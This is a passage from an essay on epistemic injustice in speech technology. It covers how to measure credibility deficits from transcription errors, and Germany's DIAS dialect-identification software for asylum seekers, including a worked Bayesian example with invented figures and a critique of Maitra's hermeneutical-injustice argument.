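Neither figure measures credibility. Quaresmini and colleagues call the choice of a valid proxy a central challenge, and say that a poor one could hide the harm it was supposed to reveal. Their framework can still use error data, because it allows an intermediate step between a system's output and its effect on a person's chance of being heard. For recognisers, that step would need an experiment. Researchers could record people making statements whose truth the researchers already knew, give some readers a careful transcript and others a machine's, and ask how much they believed each speaker.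 They could then estimate how much each kind of error reduces a speaker's credibility. Counting all errors equally would probably work badly, because some, such as a missing *the*, rarely make a speaker sound dishonest.

The indices also differ in what they detect. In a simulated social network of 100 people, Quaresmini and colleagues increased the influence of either one group or a random half of the users. The random boost made attention more unequal overall, but the boost for one group widened the gap between the groups much more. An auditor of recognisers would also need to compare dialects, because overall inequality doesn't show which speakers get the bad transcripts. Quaresmini and colleagues count a deficit as an injustice only when it is systematic and shaped by identity prejudice, and no index can show that prejudice caused a gap, so that requires separate evidence.

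### Software that checks where asylum seekers come from

German authorities use a program called DIAS to identify asylum seekers' dialects as a clue to their country of origin. It doesn't transcribe what they say. *Voice AI and Hermeneutical Injustice at the Border* (Suvradip Maitra, 2025) reports that scholars have criticised the authorities for treating the program's output as objective truth and using it to confirm or discredit people's accounts of who they are. The program is less accurate for rarer dialects, so their speakers are more likely to be labelled as frauds.

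Using software to judge from speech where an asylum seeker comes from is much closer to Fricker's case than a transcription error is. The applicant claims to come from a particular region, an official has to decide whether to believe it, and the software's result bears directly on that claim. An official who already suspects asylum seekers of lying may also be quick to accept a result that seems to confirm that suspicion.

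With some invented figures, we can calculate the resulting deficit. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants are truthful about their origin, and that the software reports a mismatch for 90 per cent of those who aren't. For truthful speakers of a common dialect, it wrongly reports a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, but for a rare dialect it does so 40 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, the odds that the applicant is truthful are:

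Common dialect: (0.8 × 0.1) : (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 : 0.18, or about 31 per cent

Rare dialect: (0.8 × 0.4) : (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.32 : 0.18, or 64 per cent

An official who assumes that the software works equally well for everyone will put the chance that the speaker of the rare dialect is telling the truth at 31 per cent, when the evidence supports 64 per cent. In Quaresmini and colleagues' terms, that is a deficit of 0.33. In this case, error rates for each dialect feed directly into a measure of credibility, because the software's errors concern the applicant's own claim.

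If nobody had told the official that accuracy varied, the mistake might still have been innocent. But if the official never asked because of a general suspicion of asylum seekers, all of Fricker's conditions are met. The prejudice is the official's or the institution's, since the software is again only an instrument.

Suvradip Maitra thinks this reading overlooks a hermeneutical injustice. Maitra draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people fill social roles by performing them for an audience. DIAS relies on US-based collections that favour Westernised Arabic dialects, and it treats voice quality as a sign of origin. In Maitra's view, it therefore fixes what a legitimate asylum seeker should sound like, and people who don't match may struggle to see themselves as deserving, or to convince officials that they are. That may well happen, but Maitra has not yet interviewed the people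 affected. Someone who knows which town they fled from has the concepts to say so, and their most pressing problem is that an official believes the software instead of them.
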